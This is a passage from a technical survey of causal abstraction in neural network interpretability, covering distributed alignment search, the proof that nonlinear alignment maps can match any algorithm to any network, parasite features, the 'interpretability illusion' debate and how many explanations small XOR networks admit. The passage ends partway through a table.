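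τ(network run under i) = algorithm run under ω(i)

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation doesn't show where in the network each variable is. To locate them, the researcher also has to divide the network's neurons into separate groups, one for each variable. Some neurons may be left over. The table lists this division for B2.

### Learning where a variable is

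Geiger and colleagues knew which neurons to swap in the hand-built network because they had chosen its weights. In a network trained on the matching task, researchers had earlier found no groups of neurons that held B1 and B2. They located the variables only after rotating the axes of a hidden layer, so that each variable corresponded to a few directions.

The 2023 paper *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns such a change of axes automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable will have. The method then trains an alignment map φ, an invertible function that re-describes the layer's activations:

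1. Run the network on a base and a source, and apply φ to both activations.
2. In the base's new coordinates, replace those assigned to the variable with the source's.
3. Apply φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an ordinary activation, and run the remaining layers.
4. Adjust φ to make the output that the algorithm predicts more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Afterwards, the researcher measures IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

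The two-unit network, which outputs the distance between its inputs, shows why the map matters. Suppose the algorithm computes the distance as one variable and then outputs it. With a base of (5, 2) and a source of (1, 2), swapping the distance should change the output from 3 to 1. The hidden layers are (3, 0) and (0, 1). Copying only the first neuron gives (0, 0) and an output of 0, while copying only the second gives (3, 1) and an output of 4. Now let φ convert the neurons to their sum s and difference d. The base has s = 3 and d = −3, and the source has s = 1. Swapping s gives s = 1 and d = −3, which φ⁻¹ turns into (2, −1), and the output is 1, as predicted. (A ReLU neuron never has a value of −1, a problem that also arose when deleting directions.)

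Geiger and colleagues use this two-step procedure to define implementation. A system implements an algorithm if some permitted re-description of its states, followed by a grouping of the new variables, makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the system. The definition doesn't specify which re-descriptions are permitted, and whether a system counts as implementing a given algorithm depends largely on that choice.

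### Rocks and programs

Philosophers had already argued that it is too easy to match a physical system to a program. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes Hilary Putnam's theorem that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton without input and output. A rock, for example, is always changing slightly and never returns to exactly the same state. Suppose an automaton goes through the states X, Y, X while the rock goes through r1, r2, r3. If we define X as "r1 or r3" and Y as "r2", the rock has gone through the automaton's states in the right order. John Searle published a similar argument in 1992.

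David Chalmers replied that the matching in these arguments leaves out most of what a program is. A program's state usually has several parts, such as B1, B2 and C in the circuit, and a system that runs the program needs a separate physical part for each. These physical parts must also have the right causal connections, including in situations that never come up. For example, the circuit would have output 1 if B2 had been different, so in a system that implements the circuit, changing the part that matches B2 must lead to the state that matches an output of 1. Putnam's construction doesn't ensure that the rock would have moved to the right state if it had started in a different one.

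Interchange interventions may not meet both demands, although they seem to. Each variable has its own coordinates, and the swaps create combinations of values that might never occur on a single input. But these are coordinates of the re-described activation, and an alignment map can put any information into each of them.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test empty. If a researcher may use any invertible alignment map, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, given five assumptions:

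- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation would lead the network to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
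- The network gives the correct answer on every input.

These are mild conditions for a language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail for models with large vocabularies, which may be unable to produce certain words, but this seems to be rare in practice.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. In a layer with two coordinates, one for the variable and one spare, the map can rewrite the activation for input 7 as (7, 7) and the activation for input 12 as (12, 12), because no two inputs share an activation. Each coordinate then identifies the input, so the first coordinate alone determines the variable's value.

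If input 7 is the base and input 12 is the source, swapping the variable gives (12, 7), which no input produces. The researcher can therefore match this pair to an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer for the swap. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. Slightly different activations give the same output, so infinitely many would work, and each mixed pair can have its own, which keeps the map invertible. If the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the network's own answer is correct by the fifth assumption.

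Matching the network to a different algorithm only requires different entries for the mixed pairs. The map already determines what the output should be, so the later layers contribute only their ability to produce any output. Sutter and colleagues extend the construction layer by layer to networks of any depth and to swaps of several variables at once. The map therefore formally passes Chalmers's test, although every "part" contains the entire input.

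The hand-built network violates the second assumption, because the inputs 0000 and 0011 both give a first hidden layer of zeros. The cross-paired circuit has different intermediate values for these two inputs. No map can recover that difference from identical activations, so we can rule out the cross-paired circuit as a description of either hidden layer. Trained networks rarely discard information this completely. Sutter and colleagues found no two identical activations among 1,280,000 inputs to a small network they trained.

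### What learned maps can match

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to learn from data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. They began with the matching task, using four random lists of numbers as the objects and a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. They compared three kinds of map. With the identity map, they left the neurons as they were and searched for the best ones to swap. The linear map rotates or reflects the axes. The nonlinear map is itself a neural network that can always be run in reverse.

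For the algorithm that computes both equalities and then compares them, the identity map generally did worst. Linear maps did well in the earlier layers and much worse in the third. A researcher who used only linear maps would conclude that the network computes the equalities early and that they are no longer available as separate variables later. With nonlinear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the results no longer indicated which layers contain the variables. The same happened for an algorithm that computes only the left equality as a separate step.

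They then tried networks with random weights. The most complex maps still reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in the first layer, even though these networks had learned nothing about equality. As training progressed, simpler maps began to score well too.

In a further experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm the network used because they had trained it to use that one. The task was to decide whether

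(x1 = x2 and x3 = x4) or (x3 = x4 and x5 = x6)

is true. One algorithm computes the two bracketed conditions and joins them with "or". Another uses the fact that x3 = x4 appears in both brackets. It computes x3 = x4 separately, computes whether x1 = x2 or x5 = x6, and joins the results with "and". The two algorithms give the same answer on every input but have different intermediate variables.

| Algorithm the network learned to use | Linear map, that algorithm | Linear map, the other algorithm | Nonlinear map |
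|---|---|---|---|
| Two brackets joined by "or" | perfect | about 75% | nearly the same for both |
| x3 = x4 computed separately | perfect | about 65% | perfect for both |

The figures for linear maps come from the second layer. Linear maps identified the right algorithm each time, while nonlinear maps failed to distinguish between the algorithms. This is the clearest evidence that the theorem matters in practice. It is weaker evidence in favour of linear maps, because the training forced the network to keep each variable in particular neurons, which made the variables easy to find with a linear map.

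### Language models that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification. Given a text such as "Anna and Ben went to the market. Ben gave a pear to", the model should continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other person's name. If a researcher replaces this variable's value with the value from a text in which the first person is the giver, the model should answer "Ben".

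Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps gave perfect or nearly perfect IIA for models of every size before training, when their weights were random. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage. After full training, the two smaller models had lower IIA than they had with random weights. Sutter and colleagues suggest that long training had squeezed these models' activations into fewer directions, which made the information harder for the map to reach.

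The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these results. They are also hard to reconcile with the claim that the maps reveal an algorithm, because a network that can't do the task isn't running an algorithm for it.

A low score can also be misleading. When Sutter and colleagues trained one map, they saw no progress for about 2,000 steps before its error suddenly dropped, so someone who had stopped earlier would have reported a failure. They also couldn't find a map that matched the algorithm to a version of the 410-million-parameter model trained from a different random seed, even though that model had learned the task. They suspect they hadn't trained the map well enough.

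### The algorithm that didn't fit

One algorithm for the matching task had an IIA near 50 per cent with identity, linear and nonlinear maps, even though the theorem covers it. This algorithm copies the first object, x1, into a variable and then computes the answer in a single step from this copy and the other three objects.

Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason by varying the number of training examples. With the usual 1,280,000, a nonlinear map couldn't exceed 55 per cent accuracy even on the examples it had trained on. With only 1,000, it reached over 99 per cent on them. The map could therefore memorise a small set of swaps but lacked the capacity for a large one.

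This is partly because inputs that agree on both equalities can have almost identical activations, even when the objects are different. In the third layer, the smallest distance between two such activations was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differ on at least one equality. The activations still encode the identity of x1, but only in tiny differences that a map would have to magnify.

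Geiger and colleagues cite this failure as a sign that the theorem's maps are hard to find. Such a map was hard to find for this algorithm, but maps of the same kind easily matched several others to the network, including some it didn't use. The failure shows that limiting a map's capacity can still rule out some algorithms. How many it rules out depends on the capacity the researcher allows.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

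Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep their definition. In their view, explaining something causally means being able to say what would happen if things were different, and to control the result. A map from the theorem allows both, because a researcher can use it to set each variable of the algorithm without disturbing the others, and the network responds as the algorithm predicts. They compare the theorem with older results showing that any system that performs a task well enough must contain some structure corresponding to a model of its surroundings. Those results don't limit how complicated the correspondence can be.

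The permissive definition is consistent, but it makes "implements" a very weak word. In the lookup-table construction, the researcher controls the output by working out the answer and then choosing an activation that produces it. This control doesn't show that the network can work out the answer itself. Under the permissive definition, two large networks that solve the same task implement all the same algorithms, so the word can't be used to describe how they differ inside.

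Geiger and colleagues recover the difference by separating implementation from good explanation. They think we could hardly ask for more than control if we wanted to understand only one network on a fixed list of inputs. But researchers almost always also want to predict, from a small sample of a network's behaviour, what it will do on other inputs and how further training will change it. Some tasks, such as summarising a text, have no complete list of inputs. An algorithm explains a network's behaviour well if it helps with these predictions, which it will do only if the network treats new inputs as further instances of the same problem.

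Huang and colleagues (2025) located variables in language models using only linear maps, and found that these variables helped predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task. One task asks whether a price lies between two numbers. Changing the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira doesn't change the comparison, but it could cause errors in a model that had learned a narrower method. The models tended to answer the new version correctly when they used the same variables as in the original.

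Researchers could instead restrict the maps by requiring "natural" parts, or by first deciding what the states represent, as Shagrir does with the adder. Geiger and colleagues point out that either restriction must rely on something other than control. Their own appeal to prediction does too, but researchers can at least check predictions. Researchers can't use prediction to decide in advance which maps to allow, and Geiger and colleagues expect the answer to vary between brains and networks and from task to task.

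### Limiting the maps to linear ones

A linear map can't act as a lookup table, so restricting DAS to linear maps blocks the proof. The case for linear probes also supports the restriction, since the next layer can easily read a variable that lies along a direction. Most published work of this kind assumes that networks store variables linearly. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance.

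Sutter and colleagues find this last result suggestive but say they can't turn it into an argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even these maps may have been learning part of the task. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that invertible linear maps can match a network to an algorithm it doesn't run.

The restriction can also hide variables that a network does use. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat a list of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the list as the size of the activation along that direction. A simplified version with two symbols, written as 1 and −1, needs only one number:

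h = 10 × (first symbol) + (second symbol)

The four possible lists give h values of 11, 9, −9 and −11. The sign of h reveals the first symbol, and subtracting that symbol's contribution reveals the second. But h is a single number, so a linear map can only rescale it, and swapping the result always replaces both symbols. Someone limited to linear maps would conclude that the network has no separate variable for the second symbol, although repeating the list requires one.

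It is less clear whether large language models do anything similar. Recent studies have found the days of the week arranged in a circle (Engels and colleagues, 2025) and numbers arranged along a helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025). These findings rule out the claim that every variable is a single direction. People often cite them as evidence against linear representation, which is a weaker claim, but a circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can swap both coordinates of the plane together. Geiger and colleagues, who also discuss the recurrent networks, knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a nonlinear map. They still expect researchers to have to deal with more complicated shapes, and cite two 2026 studies on the shapes that models naturally produce.

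Arithmetic is a possible exception. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 per cent of two-digit additions right, but in a 2025 benchmark, rotations failed to locate a variable for carrying the one. *Parasite Features* reports that a slightly more general kind of linear map did match the model to the carrying algorithm, but that the match was spurious. The model may store the carry nonlinearly, or it may have no such variable because it adds numbers by some method other than the one taught in schools. A powerful nonlinear map would probably succeed in either case, so its success wouldn't show which explanation is right. This is the dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' 2025 paper.

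### Preferring simple maps

Researchers could allow nonlinear maps but penalize their complexity. The experiments give this idea some support. Early in training, only deep maps matched the 410-million-parameter Pythia model to the algorithm with near-perfect IIA, but by the end one- and two-layer maps did too. The network was presumably doing more of the computation itself by then, since a simpler map was enough.

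Choosing a limit on the map's complexity is difficult, as in the debate over probe complexity. A one-layer map may be too powerful for one network and too weak for another. In the example with two symbols, the network uses a nonlinear code, and the rule would penalise the correct map for describing it. The number of layers also depends on the type of map, since a function that takes eight layers in one design might take two in another.

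Comparing a trained network with a random one avoids part of this problem. If the same kind of map scores 99 per cent on a trained network and 80 per cent on one with random weights, only the gap is evidence about what training has produced. The nonlinear maps scored perfectly on the untrained Pythia models, so there would be no gap, and the trained model's score would not be evidence about training. But the comparison can't distinguish between two algorithms that both fit the trained network perfectly.

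*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges that measuring consistency under intervention doesn't rule out maps made complicated enough to pass. It recommends keeping the groups of variables separate, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. Intervening on several variables wouldn't rule out the lookup table, which gives the right answer for swaps of any number of variables. Keeping the groups separate would rule it out if the groups had to consist of actual neurons, but that requirement would also exclude rotations, and therefore the variables that earlier work found in the trained matching network.

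### Testing maps on new inputs

A lookup table has entries only for the inputs used to build it, so testing on new inputs should expose it. Sutter and colleagues ran such a test on the Pythia models. In their main experiment, the test texts were new but contained names that had also appeared in training. When they tested with entirely different names, even complex maps could no longer match the random network to the algorithm. For the trained 410-million-parameter model, the nonlinear map still matched perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

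This is the most encouraging result for causal abstraction in the 2025 experiments, because one simple change separated a model that could do the task from one that couldn't. But the result depends heavily on what counts as new, since the random network passed when the texts were new and the names were old.

But new inputs don't always expose a bad map. In the matching task, the objects were random lists of numbers, so the test objects were almost certainly all new, yet complex maps still scored over 80 per cent on random networks. The maps had probably learned to do the comparison themselves, since a lookup table can't explain that score on new objects. A map that has learned a general rule will work on new objects whether or not the network uses that rule. In the experiment with two known algorithms, nonlinear maps matched the wrong one on unseen inputs as well.

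Geiger and colleagues' standard concerns the network's behaviour rather than the map's. Suppose a network has seen only two kinds of object, so its behaviour fits both the original circuit and the cross-paired one. The two circuits give different answers for (A, B, C, C). If the network handles new objects at all, its answer for that input supports one algorithm over the other, and getting that answer doesn't require an alignment map.

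That test can't distinguish the two algorithms for x1 to x6, because they agree on every input. For such pairs, the prediction about further learning may be more useful. Suppose researchers changed the task so that the network had to output only whether x1 = x2 or x5 = x6. A network that computes x3 = x4 separately already has the new answer as one of its variables, whereas a network that computes the two brackets has only variables that depend on x3 and x4. The first network should therefore need less retraining, provided that both are retrained starting from the layer that holds these variables.

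## Interventions that succeed through unused connections

Restricting distributed alignment search to linear maps rules out the lookup table, but it doesn't guarantee that the network uses the feature the search finds. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that has one input, x, three hidden units and one output:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, y = 2 × h2 + h3

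The output always equals x, because h3 passes the input to the output. The unit h1 is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The unit h2 is dormant, meaning it is 0 on every input, but the output would change if a researcher set it to another value.

Let x be 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. A positive output means "are" and a negative output means "is". The base has a plural subject and the source has a singular one, so swapping the subject's number should change the output from 1 to −1, and swapping h3 does this.

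In the plane formed by h1 and h2 alone, the base is at (1, 0) and the source is at (−1, 0). We can also describe this plane by the sum u = h1 + h2 and the difference w = h1 − h2. The base has u = 1 and w = 1, and the source has u = −1. Swapping u alone gives u = −1 and w = 1, which converts back to h1 = 0 and h2 = −1. The output is then 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, the same as if the researcher had swapped h3.

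| Copied from the source | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| h1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both h1 and h2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the sum h1 + h2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The sum h1 + h2 varies with the subject's number only because of h1, and it affects the output only because of h2. Swapping the sum between inputs turns a difference in h1 into a change in h2, which gives h2 a value that no input produces. The swap produces the expected output for every base and source, so h1 + h2 has an IIA of 100 per cent as a variable for number, the same as h3.

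### Name positions in GPT-2

In transformers, many combinations of neuron activations have no effect on later computation. For example, each layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, which write to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so this is true of at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activation space.

Makelov and colleagues studied indirect object identification, in which the model has to work out that Ben gave the pear to Anna. Earlier work had traced the position of the names to attention heads in layers 7 and 8, which pass it to later heads through the residual stream. The neurons of layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for name position in those neurons and another in the residual stream just after them. They then measured how much swapping the activation along each direction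 reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction of 100 per cent removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

| What they swapped | Neurons of layer 8 (% reduction) | Residual stream after layer 8 (% reduction) |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

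(For the residual stream, "disconnected" means ignored by the three attention heads that mainly read the position.)

The direction in the neurons behaves like h1 + h2. Removing its disconnected part eliminates most of its effect, and swapping all the neurons at once has no useful effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks.

Makelov and colleagues then gave the layer's neurons random weights and found a direction with an even larger effect. The success therefore seems to depend on the layer's position between the heads that send the information and those that receive it, not on what its neurons have learned. They expect similar directions in most layers of neurons between two communicating parts of a model. They also found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed the facts it recalled, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and these again failed without their disconnected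 part. This may explain an earlier finding that researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term. They argue that activations naturally vary with the input in some directions that have no effect on later computation, so an accurate description of a feature can include a part that has no such effect.

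They illustrate this with h3, which both sides accept as the right variable in the three-unit network. The output responds only to changes along (0, 2, 1). The direction of h3, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which lies along that line, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect. If a researcher removes the second part and swaps along the first, the output changes from 1 to only 0.6, so h3 fails the test meant to expose illusions.

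This calculation leaves the remaining part shorter than the original direction. If the researcher rescales that part to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output reaches −1 and h3 passes. But h1 + h2 also passes, because its remaining part points along (0, 2, 1) too. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test is unreliable in this network, although it fails by accepting both directions. In GPT-2, the later weights respond to hundreds of dimensions, so the test can distinguish between directions.

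Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Swapping the direction in the neurons changed the model's answer to the other name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they interpret as finding nothing. They point out that the preference can fall by half without changing the answer, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues argue that several parts of a model usually contribute to the same task, so a part still matters if a swap there removes nearly half the preference. The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger, because each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts and may only produce the source's answer. The experiment on names used new names, places and sentence patterns for testing.

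The two sides agree on much of the data, and both found name position in the residual stream after layer 8, but they differ over what an explanation is for. Wu and colleagues think an explanation describes how a network responds to a given set of interventions, and that more than one can be correct. They compare the three-unit network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways. Makelov and colleagues want to know how the network produces its output when nobody intervenes. They concede that the distinction is artificial in their small example, since a rotation of all three axes gives h1 + h2 the role of h3. The neurons in GPT-2 could likewise contain two real representations of name position that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because random weights give the same result and every layer between the communicating heads would need such a pair.

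Wu and colleagues' standard may be enough for controlling a model. But labelling a feature also implies that later layers use it, and Makelov and colleagues' standard is the right one for that claim. Setting h1 and h2 to 0 does not change the output for any input, so it would be wrong to say that their sum determines the network's verb.

### Gender and the plural

In *Parasite Features* (November 2026), Sutter and colleagues show that the same thing can happen without a disconnected or dormant direction. They imagine an English language model in which a direction n controls the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. They add a neuron g that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and don't connect it to anything later in the model. With simple values for n, "the man" gives (g, n) = (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1), so the model correctly follows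 both with "is".

A linear alignment map can rewrite these activations as (g, n − g). "The man" becomes (−1, 0) and "the woman" becomes (1, −2). If a researcher replaces the first coordinate of "the man" with that of "the woman", the result is (1, 0), which converts back to g = 1 and n = 1, so the model writes "are". The opposite swap gives g = −1 and n = −3, so the model writes "is". These swaps make the subject's gender seem to control whether the verb is plural.

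Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It joins a discriminative direction (here g), which separates two kinds of input, to a steering direction (here n), which changes the output. Neither has to be unusual, since in real models a discriminative direction may have other uses and a steering direction may vary on ordinary inputs. Even the combined state g = 1, n = 1 is what we would expect for "the women".

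They also prove that such a map exists under fairly mild conditions. Suppose the map pushes an activation k units along the steering direction for every unit of difference along the discriminative one. A swap between the two kinds of input must push hard enough to change the output. If the two kinds are at least 2δ apart, this requires 2δk > m + t, where t is the steering value at which the output changes and m is the largest steering value, ignoring sign, among the inputs. A swap between inputs of the same kind must not change the output, which requires sk < e, where s is the spread within each kind and e is the smallest distance from any input to the threshold. A suitable k exists if

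(m + t) / 2δ < e / s

This condition does not require the network itself to connect the two directions. The proof does assume that the network gives the algorithm's answer when nobody intervenes. The gender example violates this assumption because the model writes "the woman is", so ordinary behaviour is enough to reject the algorithm. A parasite feature is harder to recognise when the algorithm gives the right answers.

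A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it can't amplify the push. In the example, a 45-degree rotation would move "the man" only to n = 0, the boundary between "is" and "are". But if g were −3 and 3, the rotation would succeed. A second theorem gives stricter conditions under which rotations also find parasite features.

### Agreement and addition

Sutter and colleagues tested two kinds of map. One was a rotation, and the other was a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on just two of the new coordinates.

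For the false rule about gender, they used Pythia 1B, with 400 pairs for training and 50 for testing. They didn't report IIA, because several verbs can correctly follow a subject. Instead they used a score from *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark for interventions on grammar. The score measures on a logarithmic scale how much a swap favours the intended verb form, and 2.5 means that this form became about 12 times more probable relative to the other. In Pythia 1B, the more flexible map had a strong effect in many layers, and the rotation had a weaker one. In Qwen2 1.5B, the best scores were 2.83 for the flexible map and 2.03 for the rotation. In GPT-2 medium they were 2.46 and 2.53, so restricting the map to rotations didn't weaken the effect there.

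The second task was two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where rotations had failed to locate the carry. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change the first answer to 81. The flexible map, applied in layer 20, produced the expected answers with high accuracy on 1,000 new pairs.

As a control, Sutter and colleagues used the same kind of map to try to make the carry change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9. Every amount worked, with an IIA of at least 96.6 per cent. The model presumably has no variable that adds seven when it carries, so the map's success with ten is poor evidence that the model has a variable for carrying, although it doesn't show that there is none. In a further test, they made the subject of a review control its sentiment. Swapping between food and entertainment made the intended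 verdict about 37 times more probable relative to the other verdict, even though the adjectives hadn't changed.

Linear methods don't always find connections that make an intervention succeed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a rotation-based search for a carry in four-digit sums, in two versions of a language model. On new problems, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was only 1.6 and 12.5 per cent. The scoring was strict, since one digit had to change and the rest of the answer had to stay the same.

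### When are two directions independent?

To call a feature parasitic, Sutter and colleagues have to argue that its discriminative and steering directions are independent in the model. They admit that independence is hard to define, and offer two conditions that should together be sufficient but aren't necessary. The first is that the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, and the second is that moving along the discriminative direction does not affect how the steering direction controls the output.

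The first condition is convincing for gender and number, because English grammar treats them separately and a competent model should too. It doesn't help with addition, where carrying a one adds ten, so the case against the carry feature rests on the second condition.

To check this condition, the researchers moved test sums to points all over the plane the map had found and recorded the model's answers. Sums with and without a carry formed two clusters along one diagonal, both in a region where the answer stayed the same. The answer changed by ten only along the other diagonal. When they repeated the test for the real rule that a subject's number controls the verb, each cluster lay in the region for its own verb form.

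Sutter and colleagues treat the right angle between the diagonals as a sign of independence. This is weak evidence, because their map can stretch the plane, which changes angles. Even a right angle between the original directions would show only that they don't overlap. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) proves, for a model whose activations are sparse sums of features, that changing one feature has limited side effects if the features are almost perpendicular. But later layers can combine perpendicular directions. In the hand-built matching network, p and q are separate neurons in the second layer, and the output depends on whether they agree.

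The position of the clusters is better evidence because it doesn't depend on angles. Moving a sum from one cluster to the other leaves the answer unchanged, so the model doesn't seem to use that direction to determine whether to carry, at least from layer 20 onwards. It may have used the carry in an earlier layer, or it may store another copy of it.

Deleting the whole plane also had little effect. Accuracy was 98.8 per cent, compared with 99.1 per cent normally and an average of 99.12 per cent after deleting random planes. Sutter and colleagues caution that models can compensate for deleted parts, so this result doesn't prove the plane is unused.

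### Checking the later layers

Another approach is to look for states that the network never reaches on its own, such as h2 = −1. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions often produce unusual states. For example, if activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They found such states with three common methods, including distributed alignment search. Some are harmless because they have no effect on later layers, while others activate hidden pathways. Whether an unusual state matters also depends on the claim a researcher wants to make.

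Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can tell the two cases apart. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and disabling them after a successful intervention showed whether it had depended on them.

Measuring the distance from an altered activation to its nearest ordinary neighbours did not reliably distinguish successes through a planted pathway from genuine ones. On a task about "he" and "she", the planted-pathway successes tended to be closer to ordinary activations. The measure scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

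A test on the later layers did better. Liu and Chen repeated each intervention while keeping every later neuron within the range it has on ordinary prompts that lead to the same output, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. The score was 0.82 or more when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. When only the combination of values was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Parasite features may be similarly hard to detect, because their steering direction can be one that the model uses on other inputs.

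Liu and Chen also found that distributed alignment search tends to use hidden pathways. When they trained it on the "he" and "she" task with easily visible pathways in place, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes relied mainly on them. Such reliance was rare in the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8 per cent of successes depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, the figure was about 30 per cent for subject–verb agreement when they barred the search from using the genuine direction.

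No single test separates used features from joined ones in every case, because each relies on a different assumption.

| Test | Sign of a joined feature | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole component | the effect disappears | the two inputs differ only in the labelled property |
| Remove the disconnected part | the effect shrinks | the researcher knows what later layers ignore |
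| Delete the feature | the model still does the task | the model has no other copy and doesn't compensate |
| Move along the discriminative direction alone | the output stays the same | the researcher has separated the two directions correctly |
| Train the map to produce a false effect | it succeeds equally well | the model has no variable with that effect |
| Keep later neurons in their normal ranges | the effect disappears | the join pushes individual neurons out of range |

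Moving along the discriminative direction alone is the most direct of these tests because it checks whether the network itself makes the connection that the map supplies. The false-effect test is a useful first step because it shows whether a high IIA is evidence at all. Even if a feature passes both tests, its effect could still come from an unusual state in a later layer, which the range test can sometimes detect.

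## Several algorithms read in one network

The false matches in the last two sections came from alignment maps that rotate, stretch or rewrite the activations. More than one algorithm can also match a network when researchers leave the neurons as they are. Méloux, Portet and colleagues showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks so small that they could list most of the candidate explanations. They asked whether the usual criteria single out one explanation of a given behaviour, a property they call identifiability. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if data can determine the values of its parameters.

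The main example is a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

### Counting the explanations

Some researchers first find a circuit, the set of neurons and connections in a network that does a task, and then work out what its neurons compute. Others start with an algorithm and look for neurons that hold its variables. Méloux and colleagues tested both approaches.

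| Question | What counts as a perfect answer | Found in one XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Which part does the task? | it gives every output correctly after the rest is deleted | 85 circuits |
| What do its neurons compute? | each neuron behaves as a logic gate | 535.8 readings per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network run? | an IIA of 100 per cent | both of the algorithms tested |
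| Where are the algorithm's variables? | an IIA of 100 per cent | 159 mappings for the two algorithms |

To read a neuron as a gate, they chose a cutoff and counted activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. The reading had to be consistent, meaning that applying the gate to the previous neurons' 0s and 1s gave the same value as running the network and then applying the cutoff. The network had 45,543 readings of circuits and 159 mappings of algorithms. The 159 include only the mappings they call minimal, which leaves out any mapping that another one extended.

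These totals would be larger if they included value swaps. Méloux and colleagues always gave the higher range of activations the value 1, because swapping 0 and 1 changes a gate's name without changing any prediction.

The search that starts with algorithms seems to have kept some formulas that differ only by a swap of values. In another XOR network, four of 56 candidate formulas had perfect mappings. Two of them were "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". The second is the first with true and false swapped in both intermediate variables, and both formulas matched the same neurons. The other two are related in the same way, so the four formulas amount to two algorithms.

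### Readings that disagree and readings that don't

This second network had 59 perfect circuits, with 114,230 readings in total. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, which has two neurons in the first hidden layer (a and b) and two in the next (c and d). Four are enough to show how the readings differ. NAND is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and NOR is 1 only when both inputs are 0.

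| Reading | a | b | c | d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NAND | NOR | b or not a | a or b | not c |
| 2 | NAND | NOR | b or not a | a or b | d and not c |
| 3 | NAND | NOR | b or not a | a and not b | d |
| 4 | NOR | NAND | a or not b | a or b | not c |

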